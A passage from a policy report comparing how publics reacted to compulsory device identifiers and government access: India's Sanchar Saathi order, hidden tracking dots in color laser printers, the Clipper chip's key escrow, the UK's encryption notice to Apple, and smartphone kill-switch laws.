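The government withdrew the order on December 3, five days after issuing it. Its official explanation was that the app had become popular enough without compulsion. The Ministry of Communications' *Government removes mandatory pre-installation of Sanchar Saathi App* (2025) gave a total of 14 million downloads, and the ministry pointed to about 600,000 new users in a single day. I doubt this was the main reason. Outlook Business' *DoT Revokes Mandatory Sanchar Saathi Preload on Phones Amid Privacy Backlash* noted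 that the reversal followed two days of intense criticism. The criticism may even have caused some of the downloads by publicizing the app.

It is harder to tell whether the public protest or the companies' refusal mattered more, because both came within the same two days. Apple's refusal would have been awkward for the government, which would have had to enforce the order against one of the world's best-known phone makers or back down.

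The IMEI checks continued. According to the government's year-end review, published by the Press Information Bureau (2025), the Sanchar Saathi initiative had traced about 2.6 million lost or stolen phones, returned 730,000 to their owners, and blocked 621,000 IMEIs linked to fraud. TaxGuru's *Transparency Dispute Over Government App Pre Installation Directions* (2025) reports that on December 27 the department refused a freedom-of-information request about the order but confirmed that installation was not mandatory. The rules under which the department had issued the order remained in place after the withdrawal.

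### What changed between the accepted and rejected uses

A mobile operator reads the IMEI to provide service and to block stolen phones. When apps arrived, an advertising network that read a permanent number was tracking people for its own benefit, and people couldn't reset the number to stop it. Replacing it with numbers that owners could reset removed the permanent link while keeping much of the commercial use.

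India's order had the same purpose that had made the IMEI acceptable, so a change of purpose cannot explain the protest. The order would have put government software on the owner's phone, and owners could not know what a later update might add. A network can check an IMEI without such software. The order's private delivery and the dispute about deletion made the government's assurances harder to trust.

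The voluntary app had the same sponsor and stated purpose as the compulsory one. Millions of people installed it, and it stayed in use after the order was gone, which suggests that people objected to being forced to have it. Hardly anyone minds that the IMEI is compulsory, though. Owners seem to accept a compulsory number that the network reads for a purpose they share, but want a choice about software that runs on their phones.

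## Tracking dots in color laser printers

Many color laser printers hide an identifier in the pages they print, as a pattern of tiny yellow dots. Owners are unlikely ever to see it, whereas anyone can find a phone's IMEI in its settings. Manufacturers had been adding the dots for at least nine years when the press reported the practice in 2004, and they continued afterwards.

### How the dots identify a printer

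The yellow dots are less than a millimeter across and barely show on white paper, but they look black under blue light. The best-understood pattern comes from Xerox's DocuColor printers. A team led by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, decoded it in 2005. According to EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide*, the dots form a grid 15 columns wide and 8 rows high, measuring about an inch by half an inch. The printer repeats the grid across every color page, so a torn-off piece may be enough to read it.

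Each column holds one number in binary. The lower seven rows stand for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the reader adds up the rows that contain a dot. The serial number fills three or four columns, with two digits in each, so the columns for serial number 00654321 hold 00, 65, 43 and 21. The column for 65 has dots in the 64 and 1 rows.

The top row is for catching errors. The printer adds a dot there whenever a column would otherwise have an even number of dots, so the column for 65 gets a third dot. The leftmost column does the same for the rows below the top one. If someone misreads a single dot, one row and one column will have an even number of dots, and the error is where they cross. Other columns give the date and time of printing.

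Canon's dots do not form a rectangle, and EFF had not decoded them when it published the Xerox code. Researchers at the Technical University of Dresden later collected printouts from more than a hundred printers and worked out four patterns used across 18 manufacturers, according to *Tracing Paper*, Anzuoni's history of the dots in the magazine Logic.

### From a page to a customer

The dots identify a machine, so police need other records to link it to a person. In the 1990s they used a program called BITMAP, which ran on an ordinary PC with a scanner. According to *Tracking dots in printers*, a history pieced together from government documents, the program apparently revealed only the manufacturer. Police then asked the manufacturer which machine had printed the page, and each manufacturer had a designated employee to answer them.

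EFF explained in a 2005 paper that distributors usually record who buys a printer, and that the distributor, or a manufacturer with access to its database, can look up the buyer by serial number.

Tracing a page to the printer's buyer can easily fail to identify who printed it. The buyer may have resold the printer, and a copy shop's machine leads only to the shop. The date and time then become useful, because a shop or office may know who was printing at that moment.

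### The agreement with the central banks

A 1985 study warned that color copiers posed a great potential threat to US currency and could make counterfeiting too widespread for the police to handle, according to the National Academies' *Conclusions and Recommendations from Previous National Materials Advisory Board Reports*. Anzuoni traces the first dots to the Fuji-Xerox joint venture in the mid-1980s and names Japan as the first country to require them. The history based on government documents dates the start of the system to 1993. Both dates could be right if the technology appeared in the mid-1980s and police forces began using it jointly in 1993.

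In January 1993 the central banks of the G10, a group of large economies, and European banknote printers set up a working group on copiers, the Special Study Group 2 (SSG-2). Armand (1995), the chairman of its steering committee, reported on its progress in a July 1995 letter to Alan Greenspan, the head of the US Federal Reserve. He described two technologies that would let copiers recognize banknotes and refuse to copy them, but neither was ready. A third system, for tracing the copier a counterfeiter had used, was already running. The Japan Business Machine Makers Association (JBMA), whose members then made all the world's color copiers, had developed it "voluntarily".

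The makers had reasons to volunteer. Armand's committee thought governments might eventually need laws to keep out copiers without adequate anti-counterfeiting systems, and it had asked experts to study the legal issues. Anzuoni reports, citing industry insiders, that the US government let makers know that unmarked machines might be hard to sell in the country. Yet the association could refuse a system it disliked. It resisted one of the two recognition systems, which relied on detecting special fibers in banknote paper, and in June 1998 the system's developers still had to convince the association that a revised version would work. The makers probably went along with tracing because it was cheap for them and made an import ban less likely.

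The association also controlled who could read the dots. In September 1997 the Bureau of Engraving and Printing (1997), which prints US banknotes, sent the Secret Service the JBMA's draft rules for distributing the software. Only a country's central bank or central police headquarters could apply. The association would confirm the applicant's identity through the country's embassy in Japan or the SSG-2 secretary, then send one master set for 500,000 yen. Each country named a custodian, who had to promise to keep the details confidential and the software away from criminals. The draft promise did not limit the kinds of documents police could trace.

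The budget attached to the draft assumed 22 paying countries at first and 30 eventually. According to the history, about 23 countries were receiving the floppy disks by 1998. Delegates from 21 countries met in Stockholm that June. The minutes, circulated by the Bank for International Settlements (1998), include a reminder to report any manufacturer that was slow to give information, which suggests that some manufacturers cooperated less readily than others.

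### Exposure

In 2004 the jury of the German BigBrotherAwards, mock prizes for privacy violations, gave its technology award to Canon for printing an invisible device number on every color copy. The jury noted that the user manuals did not mention the number and that copy-shop workers had confirmed that the authorities made enquiries. On October 26 PC World reported that Dutch railway police were using the codes to investigate a large ticket-forging operation. A month later it reported that the US government used them too. EFF (2005) summarized both articles when it asked the Secret Service for its records on the program.

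The dots were never completely secret. EFF's request quoted a German product sheet in which Xerox told buyers of one DocuColor model that every copy carried a normally invisible mark that could identify the machine. Xerox said many governments had asked for this. Forensic specialists had also written about Canon's version. A diligent customer could have learned that some printers marked their pages, but not what the marks contained or who was reading them.

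The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) set out to decode the dots. Its researchers printed test sheets at copy shops in San Francisco and examined them under a small microscope, then found that a blue LED flashlight and a magnifying glass were enough. They could interpret little of the patterns without the printers' serial numbers, so they asked the public to send in test sheets with details of the machines. They worked out the code by comparing these pages. EFF's *Secret Code in Color Printers Lets Government Track You* (2005) announced the result on October 17, and the group put a decoding program online. Xerox had previously indicated that only the Secret Service could read the dots.

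The marks came from inexpensive printers as well as expensive machines in print shops. Seth Schoen, the EFF technologist who led the work, said in Tom's Hardware's *Electronic Frontier Foundation decodes printer tracking dots* that the team had seen them on Dell printers costing as little as $299.

### What the makers and lawmakers did next

Benjamin Mako Hill and other members of a research group at the MIT Media Lab started a campaign called Seeing Yellow. EFF urged printer owners to use its website to complain to manufacturers. Satu Hassi, a Finnish Green member of the European Parliament, asked whether the dots were legal.

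Frattini (2008) answered for the European Commission in January 2008, in *Answer given by Mr Frattini on behalf of the Commission*. He wrote that he knew of no national or EU law specifically governing the tracking, and that the information did not necessarily relate to an identifiable person. Where it did, he thought the processing "may give rise to the violation of fundamental human rights". He added that EU data protection law applied whatever the technology.

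EFF welcomed the answer and asked how hard the EU would press the United States, since the dots appeared to be American policy. But European central bankers had leading roles from the start, according to papers about SSG-2 among the 650 pages that the Bureau of Engraving and Printing released to EFF that December. Europol, the EU's police agency, had also been building up a tracing service since 2000, though Frattini did not mention it in his answer.

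None of this led to a law on the dots, and no maker appears to have dropped them in response. According to the abstract of *Analysis of Printer Watermarking Techniques*, a 2014 paper, no law required makers to track their customers or prevented them from ending the practice or offering an opt-out. Xerox abandoned the pattern that EFF had decoded, but this was not a concession to critics, since Anzuoni still found Xerox pages with tracking dots that the Dresden researchers' software could not read.

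In 2015 EFF added a warning to its *List of Printers Which Do or Do Not Display Tracking Dots*. Some of the released papers suggested that all major makers of color laser printers had a secret agreement with governments to keep their output traceable. EFF did not know whether this was correct, but thought it safest to assume that every modern color laser printer includes some tracking information. It offered to publish a denial from any manufacturer. In a 2017 notice, EFF said it was likely that all recent commercial models print some kind of code, not necessarily yellow dots. EFF no longer updates the list, so its view of current printers is an informed assumption that is not based on tests of recent models.

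The outcome is "tolerated" by the definitions used for the other cases. The dots stayed in use despite a campaign against them, and most printer owners have probably never heard of them.

### Use beyond banknotes

The dots were meant to catch people who forged banknotes, but their sponsors gave the public no explanation when the dots first appeared. After the dots were exposed, the Secret Service said publicly that it used the information only in criminal counterfeiting investigations. Peter Crean, a senior research fellow at Xerox, told EFF that the company handled the agency's requests case by case and identified machines only when the document was suspected counterfeit currency.

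Even if both statements were true, they covered one agency and one company. The Dutch railway police were already tracing forged tickets, which are not currency. Europol was involved on a larger scale. In 2000 it reported work on a register of counterfeit money made on traceable copiers. In 2003 the Council of the EU agreed to fund a center at Europol to hold decoded dots together with investigative data, including personal data on companies and individuals. The Council's document described the technique as one used "inter alia" for counterfeiting banknotes, which left room for other uses. By 2009 Europol could decode the dots itself and was training police forces. Ukraine and Turkey were among the countries that most often asked for its help.

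According to the history drawn from government documents, Europol was by 2007 handling more requests about documents than about forged euros. This is the most direct evidence of large-scale function creep, but the history gives no figures and does not specify the kind of documents. Tracing forged passports or permits would be a modest step from tracing forged money, and few people would object to it. Tracing leaflets or leaked papers would be much more serious, but the history contains no evidence of it. Europol's listed priorities for 2008 included euro counterfeiting and not forged documents, but police could still have sent many requests about them. The Dutch case makes it plausible that document requests outnumbered those about euros, though that comparison rests on one writer's reading of the records.

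Investigators wanted to trace leaks long before the dots existed. In 1971 activists copied files stolen from an FBI office and sent the copies to newspapers. According to Anzuoni, Xerox helped the FBI identify the model of copier and supplied a list of customers who leased it, then refused to cooperate further. A code on the pages would have identified the individual machine. The FBI never prosecuted anyone.

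The best-known leak case in which investigators may have used the dots is that of Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). On June 5, 2017, The Intercept published a secret NSA report on Russian hacking with the dots still visible. The security researcher Robert Graham decoded them with EFF's tool. Techdirt's *How Document-Tracking Dots Helped The FBI Track Down Russian Hacking Doc Leaker* (2017) reported that the dots encoded the printer's serial number and a printing time of 6:20 on May 9.

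Despite that headline, it is unclear whether the dots helped the FBI. The Justice Department announced Winner's arrest within hours of publication, so investigators had identified her before outsiders decoded anything. Investigators could have used the dots, since The Intercept had sent the NSA scans on May 30 to check that the report was genuine. But the NSA logs what its staff print, so it could have identified who printed the report without them. Anzuoni notes that neither the Justice Department nor the FBI mentioned the dots in announcing the arrest. The case still shows how much the dots can reveal when an employer owns the printer and keeps such logs.

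### The case for tracing

The dots have helped solve crimes. *Forensic Evidence Relative to Canon Full Colour Photocopies* describes an investigation into bundles of forged Canadian $5 and $20 notes that police had seized at a house. The examiners concluded that decoding could link a copier directly to its counterfeits, and they also found traces of a banknote image on a drum inside the suspected machine. Stone (1998), summarizing two years of SSG-2's work, called the tracing system a success with police forces in several parts of the world. He gave no number of convictions and had an interest in the program.

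Tracing also had a practical advantage over the systems that blocked copying. One such system needed a special mark on the banknote, so central banks had to redesign their notes, and Armand feared that counterfeiters might get around it once they knew what the mark did. Tracing worked on notes already in circulation and, as the Dutch police found, on other documents.

The argument is weak because the blocking systems soon arrived. Makers agreed to put banknote detectors in new lines of color laser copiers that went into production after January 1, 1997. A separate system for personal computers followed, and the Bank for International Settlements announced it publicly in *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* (2004). In *Basic statement about companies deploying CDS*, a set of draft answers for the press, officials said that all the major inkjet makers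 were cooperating and that the system would not track individual PC use. EFF knows of no inkjet printer that deliberately encodes its serial number in its output.

Central banks therefore seem to have accepted blocking without tracing for the printers that most households owned. This makes it harder to argue that laser printers need both. A defender of the dots could reply that laser copies are better forgeries, or that blocking stops only casual counterfeiters, which was all SSG-2 expected of it. The released papers do not compare how many counterfeiters each method stopped or caught.

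### Why the dots survived exposure

The tracking dots were at least as objectionable as the processor serial number that Intel soon gave up. Printer makers had hidden the dots, outsiders could use them without the owner's agreement, and owners could not turn them off. According to FindLaw's *Printers and Privacy*, removing the chip that produced them would apparently break the printer.

The lack of a rival product only partly explains why buyers accepted tracking dots. EFF's testers saw no yellow dots from any of the 14 Oki models or four Samsung models on its list, or from many of Xerox's Phaser printers, so a worried buyer in 2005 could apparently have chosen one of these. But EFF warned that the printers might use some other mark that its testers could not detect, so buyers could not be sure they were unmarked. Inkjets were a safer choice and suited households that printed a few color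 pages, though not offices with heavy printing. There is no sign that buyers switched to inkjets to avoid tracking dots.

Owners also had little reason to look for another printer, because the dots do not spoil the page or stop anyone from printing. A Pentium III owner could visit a web page and watch it read the processor's number, whereas a printer owner needs a blue light and a magnifying glass to see the dots. Software can mask or remove some patterns, which gives the few people who care most an option besides protest. The harm was also remote, since EFF's strongest examples, such as a government tracing an anonymous pamphlet, were hypothetical. The known targets were people forging money or tickets.

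Timing probably worked against the campaign too. Intel's critics started before the Pentium III went on sale, when Intel still had a launch to protect. The dots came to light after the printers had been on sale for years, and there was no single company to boycott. There was also no statute to repeal, because the system rested on an arrangement that its sponsors called voluntary.

That arrangement probably mattered most to the manufacturers. A company that dropped the dots on its own would have gained few customers, since hardly anyone checks for them, and governments might have treated its printers as counterfeiting tools.

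## The Clipper chip and key escrow

Governments and copier makers arranged the tracing of color copies without telling the public, but the US government announced the Clipper chip in a press release on April 16, 1993. The chip would encrypt telephone calls, and the government would keep a copy of each chip's key so that police with a court order could still listen. This arrangement, in which an outside body holds copies of encryption keys so that authorities can read messages, is called key escrow. Buying the chip was voluntary, and hardly anyone outside the government bought it.

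### How a Clipper call worked

The scheme was a response to the TSD-3600, a box AT&T announced in 1992 that fitted between a telephone's base and its handset and encrypted calls to anyone else who had one. It used DES (the Data Encryption Standard), a published cipher that the government had approved for its own use. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, writes in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the government feared criminals would use the boxes to defeat wiretaps. By his account, the NSA hurriedly drew up an alternative, officials persuaded AT&T to adopt it, and the company recalled the DES model.

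When two callers switched to secure mode, their boxes agreed on a session key, a secret number used only for that call. The Clipper chip used this key to encrypt the conversation with Skipjack, a classified cipher designed by the NSA. Skipjack's keys were 80 bits long, compared with 56 bits for DES, so there were 2^24 (nearly 17 million) times as many possible keys to try.

Each chip also sent a Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF, with the call. The field held the chip's serial number, a checksum and the session key. The chip encrypted the session key with a permanent unit key unique to that chip, then encrypted the whole field with a family key common to all compatible chips. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had received a field it accepted as valid.

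A wiretap would have worked like this:

1. Agents with a court order record the call, including the LEAF.
2. They decrypt the LEAF with the family key, which gives them the serial number and the session key, still encrypted.
3. They send the serial number and proof of their legal authority to two escrow agencies, and each agency returns its share of the unit key.
4. They combine the shares, use the unit key to decrypt the session key, and use the session key to decrypt the call.

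Each share was a full 80-bit number. To combine two shares, a computer compares them bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ, so shares beginning 1011 and 0110 give a key beginning 1101. Someone who stole only one share would learn nothing about the key, because any key would still be possible.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, published the standard for the chip in February 1994 as *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994). Commerce was to hold one key share and the Treasury the other, according to a MacNeil/Lehrer television report. A year earlier, FBI director William Sessions had sent the White House a briefing on the plan, recommending that two disinterested agencies outside law enforcement hold the shares (Sessions 1993). The Treasury only loosely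 fit that description, since it then ran the Secret Service.

An industry group told NIST that anyone who obtained a phone's permanent unit key could decrypt everything the phone had ever encrypted or would encrypt, including calls outside the dates of a warrant. NIST answered that procedures would have to deal with this. The first chip had no technical control against it, although later designs could add one.

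### An announced feature with a secret cipher

The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced the chip and explained its purpose and who could get the keys, but it did not reveal how the chip's cipher, Skipjack, worked. NIST said that anyone who knew the cipher could build a phone with the same strong encryption and no access field. For the same reason, Clipper had to be a tamper-resistant chip rather than software, which users could easily have altered. One study estimated that specialized laboratories would need one to four years and $1 million to $4 million to defeat the chip's tamper resistance.

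The White House offered to let outside experts examine the cipher, Skipjack, and report their findings, and NIST said the cipher contained no trap doors. Critics could not verify this themselves until the NSA published Skipjack in 1998, after the government had abandoned Clipper.

Officials stressed that the program was voluntary, and no one had to buy the chip. But a Clipper phone fails the opt-in test used for the other cases. It sent the access field with every secure call and the owner could not switch this off, so control clearly lay with outsiders. The owner's only real choice was whether to buy the phone, so the program was voluntary more in the sense that buyers had alternatives than in the sense that they opted in.

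The stated purpose did include a benefit for owners, at least those who were not worried about American police. They would get stronger encryption than DES to protect them against business rivals, criminals and foreign spies.

Publicity for the program did not always reach customers. *Response to NAS Crypto Questions* (Shostack, 1994) describes two of the phones on display at a hacker conference that August. Their documents did not mention Clipper but disclaimed responsibility if the government or anyone else tapped the phone.

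Many critics also doubted that the program would stay voluntary. In its 1993 questions and answers, the White House left open whether the administration would restrict stronger encryption if the chip did not solve the problem, calling this "a fundamental policy question" for a later review. By February 1994 the administration had promised not to propose laws limiting encryption, but the suspicion had already spread.

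### Who objected, and how many

NIST received comments on its draft standard from 22 government bodies, 22 industry organizations and 276 individuals. Nearly all of the industry and individual comments were hostile. Fewer people wrote unprompted than the total suggests, since the EFF had collected 225 of the comments by email and forwarded them, and more than 80 percent repeated the EFF's points. Two hundred individuals wanted guarantees that the standard was not a first step toward banning other encryption. The industry responses are harder to attribute to a campaign. Nineteen of the 22 organizations complained of too little detail about the escrow system, as did seven government bodies, and 15 organizations objected to the secret cipher.

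In January 1994, before NIST had approved the standard, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) coordinated a letter in which more than three dozen cryptographers and security and privacy experts urged President Clinton to drop the plan. The group also ran an internet petition. CPSR's *Clipper Petition Delivered to White House* (1994) reported more than 47,000 signatures by April 29, nearly a thousand of them from government and military sites. The signers included Whitfield Diffie, Martin Hellman and Ronald Rivest, who had invented much of modern cryptography. The signers all had internet access, so in 1994 they were hardly a cross-section of the public.

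*Who Should Keep the Keys?* (Elmer-DeWitt, 1994) reported a Yankelovich Partners poll of 1,000 Americans for Time and CNN. Two-thirds thought protecting the privacy of phone calls was more important than preserving police wiretaps. After the pollsters told respondents about the chip, 80 percent opposed it. Few of them can have known much about Clipper beforehand, so that figure probably measures a first reaction to a short description. The two-thirds figure is the better guide to settled opinion.

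Industry worried about losing foreign sales, because customers abroad would not want equipment that American agencies could tap and could buy strong encryption elsewhere. "Industry is unanimous on this," an Apple lobbyist told Time, but only eight of the 22 industry organizations that commented to NIST said the standard would make American companies less competitive abroad. NIST replied that companies remained free to make other encryption products, and the White House expected to license Clipper exports case by case for American firms' own use overseas. Neither response addressed foreign customers' objection that Washington would hold the keys.

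Opponents came from across the political spectrum, according to New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars*. Blaze also raised technical doubts in 1994 by finding a flaw in the chip's safeguards that would have let users keep the strong encryption while making the access field useless to the government.

### Sales and rival products

The government intended to create the market itself. Sessions told the White House that AT&T would have 9,000 of the phones ready for federal purchase by April 1993, at about $1,000 each. The $9 million would probably come from a Justice Department fund of seized assets, which the president's directive told the Attorney General to use. Elmer-DeWitt described a marketing strategy in which bulk buying would make Clipper cheaper and export restrictions would hold back its rivals. If the chip became standard equipment, anyone with a different system might have nobody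 to call.

A secure call needed a compatible box at each end, and a pair cost $2,600 at the price Shostack gave. Blaze wrote in a photo caption, *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, that the government became the only major customer, and that most of the phones it bought sat unopened in storage for over ten years. He blamed the price as well as the escrow. Only AT&T released a full product based on the system, and it eventually sold the division responsible. The number of private buyers is unclear, but it must have been small.

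People who wanted encryption had alternatives to Clipper. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann gave away PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a program that encrypted email and files, on the internet. By early 1994 he was working on a version for voice, and American computer makers were preparing to adopt a strong standard of their own. These rivals ran on computers that people already owned, whereas Clipper required a special chip. The market for telephone encryption was narrower, and the government had removed one alternative there by getting AT&T to recall its DES model. Buyers who disliked Clipper could still use an ordinary, unencrypted phone, as nearly everyone did.

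It is hard to say how much of Clipper's failure was due to key escrow, since encrypted telephones were expensive and few people wanted one. Federal agencies had no privacy objection to Clipper, yet they apparently never used most of their Clipper phones. This suggests that weak demand contributed to the failure, as well as hostility to government access.

### Escrow in return for export licenses

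After Clipper, the administration looked for a form of escrow that computer companies would accept. In July 1994 Vice President Al Gore wrote to Representative Maria Cantwell, who had sponsored a bill to loosen the export rules on encryption, that the government would consider systems that worked in software and did not rely on a classified cipher. The export rules gave the administration bargaining power. American law treated encryption as a munition, so companies could sell it freely at home but needed a license to sell it abroad. Since few software companies wanted to maintain two versions of a product, the rules also weakened the encryption available to Americans.

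In 1995 officials offered easier export of software with keys of up to 64 bits if approved agents held copies of the keys. Industry showed little interest. From the start of 1997 companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to build in "key recovery", a newer name for much the same idea. This was a better offer because companies could sell a stronger product immediately and deal with the promise later. But the policy depended on foreign competitors not selling strong encryption freely, and many already did. In September 1998 the government allowed 56-bit exports without the promise. New rules in January 2000 removed most of the remaining limits on commercial encryption, and the escrow plans ended too.

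*A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a study of why the policy failed, lists four explanations from earlier writers: the spread of public knowledge about cryptography, court challenges to the export rules, opposition in Congress, and industry's fears for its growth abroad. It adds that the literature has done little to establish how much each contributed. Pednekar-Magal and Shields thought that the White House withdrew Clipper because Congress would otherwise have ended it through the SAFE bill, which would have relaxed the export rules. That explanation seems to fit the later plans better, since the bill first appeared in 1996, after the chip had already failed.

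### The argument for access and the replies

The government's best argument was that it wanted to keep a power it already had. Police with a court order could listen to a suspect's calls, but cheap encryption would soon make those calls unintelligible. Courts authorized 1,154 wiretaps in 1994, about three-quarters of them in drug cases. The chip created no new legal authority. Agents would still need a judge's approval, and would also have to convince two separate key holders. The public would get better encryption than it had, so on this view only people under lawful investigation stood to lose. The White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) warned that terrorists and drug dealers could use the same technology that protected business secrets.

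An obvious objection was that criminals would not buy a phone that the government could tap. NIST answered that the administration wanted to spread escrowed devices widely and make strong encryption affordable. This answer has some merit, because criminals talked on ordinary phones for decades knowing that police could tap them, and they might have used whatever came built in. But the argument holds only if nearly every phone has the chip, which a voluntary program could not achieve while buyers had alternatives. The government's case therefore seems to require compulsion, which may be why so few people were convinced by assurances that the program would stay voluntary.

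Another objection concerned the stored keys. In its own briefing, the FBI accepted that a compromise of the list of chip keys could allow unauthorized access, and that losing the list would shut out lawful users as well. It therefore asked for procedures that were flawless and would also "create a strong perception" of being so. In 1997 eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Blaze, Diffie and Schneier, published a report on such schemes. The updated edition, *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998), argued that systems with government access would be less secure, more expensive and harder to use than systems without it. Even if every official is honest, a store of keys gives thieves a target that would otherwise not exist.

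Most of the same group returned to the subject in 2015 with *Keys Under Doormats*, after officials in the United States and Britain had again asked for access to encrypted messages and devices. They thought the danger had grown since 1997, because far more of the economy depended on networked computers. Many systems had also begun to discard each session key after use, so that a later theft of keys would not expose earlier messages. A permanent access key would undo this protection. They also asked which governments should have access to a product sold around the world.

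Both reports are expert judgments about risk. Clipper's history cannot show whether they were right, because so few people used it that its key store was hardly worth stealing. But the reports were written by people who knew the technology as well as anyone outside government, and supporters of access never produced a working large-scale system as a counterexample. Nvidia, which designs AI chips, cited Clipper as a warning in 2025 when it argued against building kill switches into its products.

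### The UK order to Apple

Britain revived the dispute in 2025 with a secret, compulsory order concerning Advanced Data Protection (ADP), a setting that customers can choose to turn on for iCloud, Apple's online storage service. By default, Apple holds the keys to customers' backups and photos and can hand over the contents in response to a lawful request. With ADP on, only the customer's own devices hold the keys to most of the data, so Apple cannot read it.

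The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the Home Secretary give a company a "technical capability notice", an order to maintain the ability to help with investigations. On February 7, 2025, the Washington Post reported that Apple had received one. Two weeks later Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection (ADP) to new users in the UK, which removed their option of end-to-end encryption for ten kinds of data, including backups, photos and notes. Messages, calls and the 15 kinds of iCloud data that have this protection by default were unaffected. Apple did not mention an order in its notice to customers, but repeated that it had never built "a backdoor or master key" and never would. It could not switch ADP off for existing users, so they would have to do that themselves to keep their iCloud accounts.

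Apple avoided building a new means of access, but for most British customers the government got much of what it wanted. New users have only the standard setting, under which Apple can read their backups. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, observed that Apple appeared to have complied in effect by withdrawing the feature. Clipper never achieved as much for telephone calls. The UK could pressure a company that already stored its customers' data, so it did not need to persuade anyone to buy anything.

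When Apple challenged the order, the Home Office argued that even the existence of the case should stay secret. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal rejected this on April 7 in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025) and made the parties and the subject public. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand, which she said would have reached Americans' data. The Financial Times reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. According to Telecompaper's *Apple files complaint against UK govt use of secret orders*, which summarized the newspaper's reporting, the new order covered only UK users. If so, the order counts as modified, and pressure from Washington seems to have done more to change it than any reaction from British customers.

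The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. The Home Office continued to "neither confirm nor deny" that a notice existed. It told the tribunal that it had looked into the press reports and identified no government source. The judges were unconvinced, according to *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026), an Administrative Court Blog case note on the ruling. They inferred that officials had authorized the press briefings, so confirming the notice would tell hostile actors little that was new. On November 19, 2026, they confirmed that the Home Secretary had given Apple a notice, but they accepted that publishing its contents would damage national security.

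After the ruling, a government spokesperson said the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its existing ability to help the police, and compared the notice to a judge's power to authorize access to a criminal's home. Supporters of Clipper made the same argument. It describes the standard iCloud setting fairly well but not ADP, where Apple has no such ability and would have to take back keys that customers now hold.

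Nobody has yet ruled on whether the notice is lawful. Apple questions whether the Act lets ministers regulate the security a company offers its customers, and whether the interference with privacy is proportionate. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) recorded that the parties were aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), new users in the UK still could not turn ADP on in late November 2026, and Apple had set no deadline for existing users to turn it off.

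## Kill switches in smartphones

While the Home Office wanted Apple to remain able to read customers' backups, London's police wanted the company to make stolen phones useless. Most smartphones already had a function meant to do this. American politicians and journalists called it a kill switch when two states legislated for it in 2014. Weiss (2014), in *Smartphones to Get Kill Switches in California to Deter Theft*, described turning a stolen phone into "a useless brick". The function doesn't damage the phone, though, and the owner can reverse it.

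### How activation lock works

Apple introduced Activation Lock in 2013, and other makers have similar locks. On an iPhone it works like this:

1. The owner signs in to an Apple account and turns on Find My, Apple's service for locating devices. Activation Lock comes on automatically, and Apple's servers keep a record linking the phone to the account.
2. If the phone goes missing, the owner can mark it as lost from another device. According to Apple, this locks the screen with a passcode and can display a message with the owner's phone number.
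3. A thief who wipes the phone has to set it up again. Apple's *Activation Lock security* explains that the phone then sends a request to an Apple server for an activation certificate.
4. Because the phone is still linked to the old account, the setup screen asks for that account's credentials. Setup cannot continue without a valid certificate.

The lock stops a wiped phone at the setup screen even if the owner never marks it as lost or reports the theft.

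Remote wiping, which Apple has offered since 2009, only erases the owner's data, so without an activation lock a thief can still sell the phone as a working one. Blocking a phone by its IMEI works only on networks that use the shared list. An activation lock works in any country because the phone has to contact its maker's servers wherever it is.

The owner can remove the lock with a password, but Apple's servers enforce it. Apple can also remove it for someone who shows proof of purchase, and employers can manage it on phones they own. The feature therefore meets this report's test of owner control only as long as Apple follows its policy.

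### The Minnesota and California laws

Minnesota passed the first kill switch law in May 2014. Violent robberies at the University of Minnesota had given the bill urgency, according to an Associated Press report cited in MPR News' *Will the "kill switch" cellphone law help Minnesotans?* (2014). The law, now in Minnesota Statutes' *Sec. 325F.698* (2025), requires new smartphones made from July 1, 2015 to come with "antitheft functionality" or be able to download it, at no cost to the buyer. It does not define the term, and a writer at The Verge called the law toothless. The original act, the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 241--S.F.No. 1740*, also set rules for the trade in used phones.

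California's law is much more specific. State senator Mark Leno wrote the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 962* (2014), George Gascón, San Francisco's district attorney, sponsored it, and the governor signed it on August 25, 2014. It applies to phones made from the same date as Minnesota's. The main rules are in the California Code's *Section 22761* (2017):

- During setup, the phone must prompt the owner to enable the lock.
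- The lock must survive a factory reset and prevent anyone but an authorized user from reactivating the phone on a wireless network.
- An owner who recovers the phone must be able to restore it.
- The owner can decline the lock or turn it off at any time. Nobody else can do this unless the owner has chosen them.
- A government agency that wants to use the lock to interrupt service must follow a separate state law, which normally requires a judge's order first.

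Under the California Code, the lock does not have to disable calls and texts to 911, emergency alerts, or calls to an emergency number the owner has chosen in advance.

The bill's backers said it would prompt every consumer to enable the lock "as the default setting", according to iClarified's *Governor Signs Bill Requiring All Smartphones Sold in California to Have Built-In* (2014). The bill's text requires only the prompt, so a phone could comply while leaving the lock off until the owner agrees, which would pass a strict opt-in test. But a prompt that every owner has to answer will reach far more people than a switch in a settings menu.

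### Why the opposition faded

The wireless industry at first refused to adopt kill switches. In November 2013 Gascón said that American carriers had rejected Samsung's plan to ship phones with preinstalled anti-theft software, and he suspected them of protecting their income from theft insurance. CTIA, the industry's trade association, argued that hackers could learn to send the disabling command and shut down anyone's phone, including phones used by soldiers and police. It also warned that owners who recovered a phone might be unable to revive it. This concern was valid for a permanent kill switch but not for Activation Lock, which Apple had already released and owners could undo.

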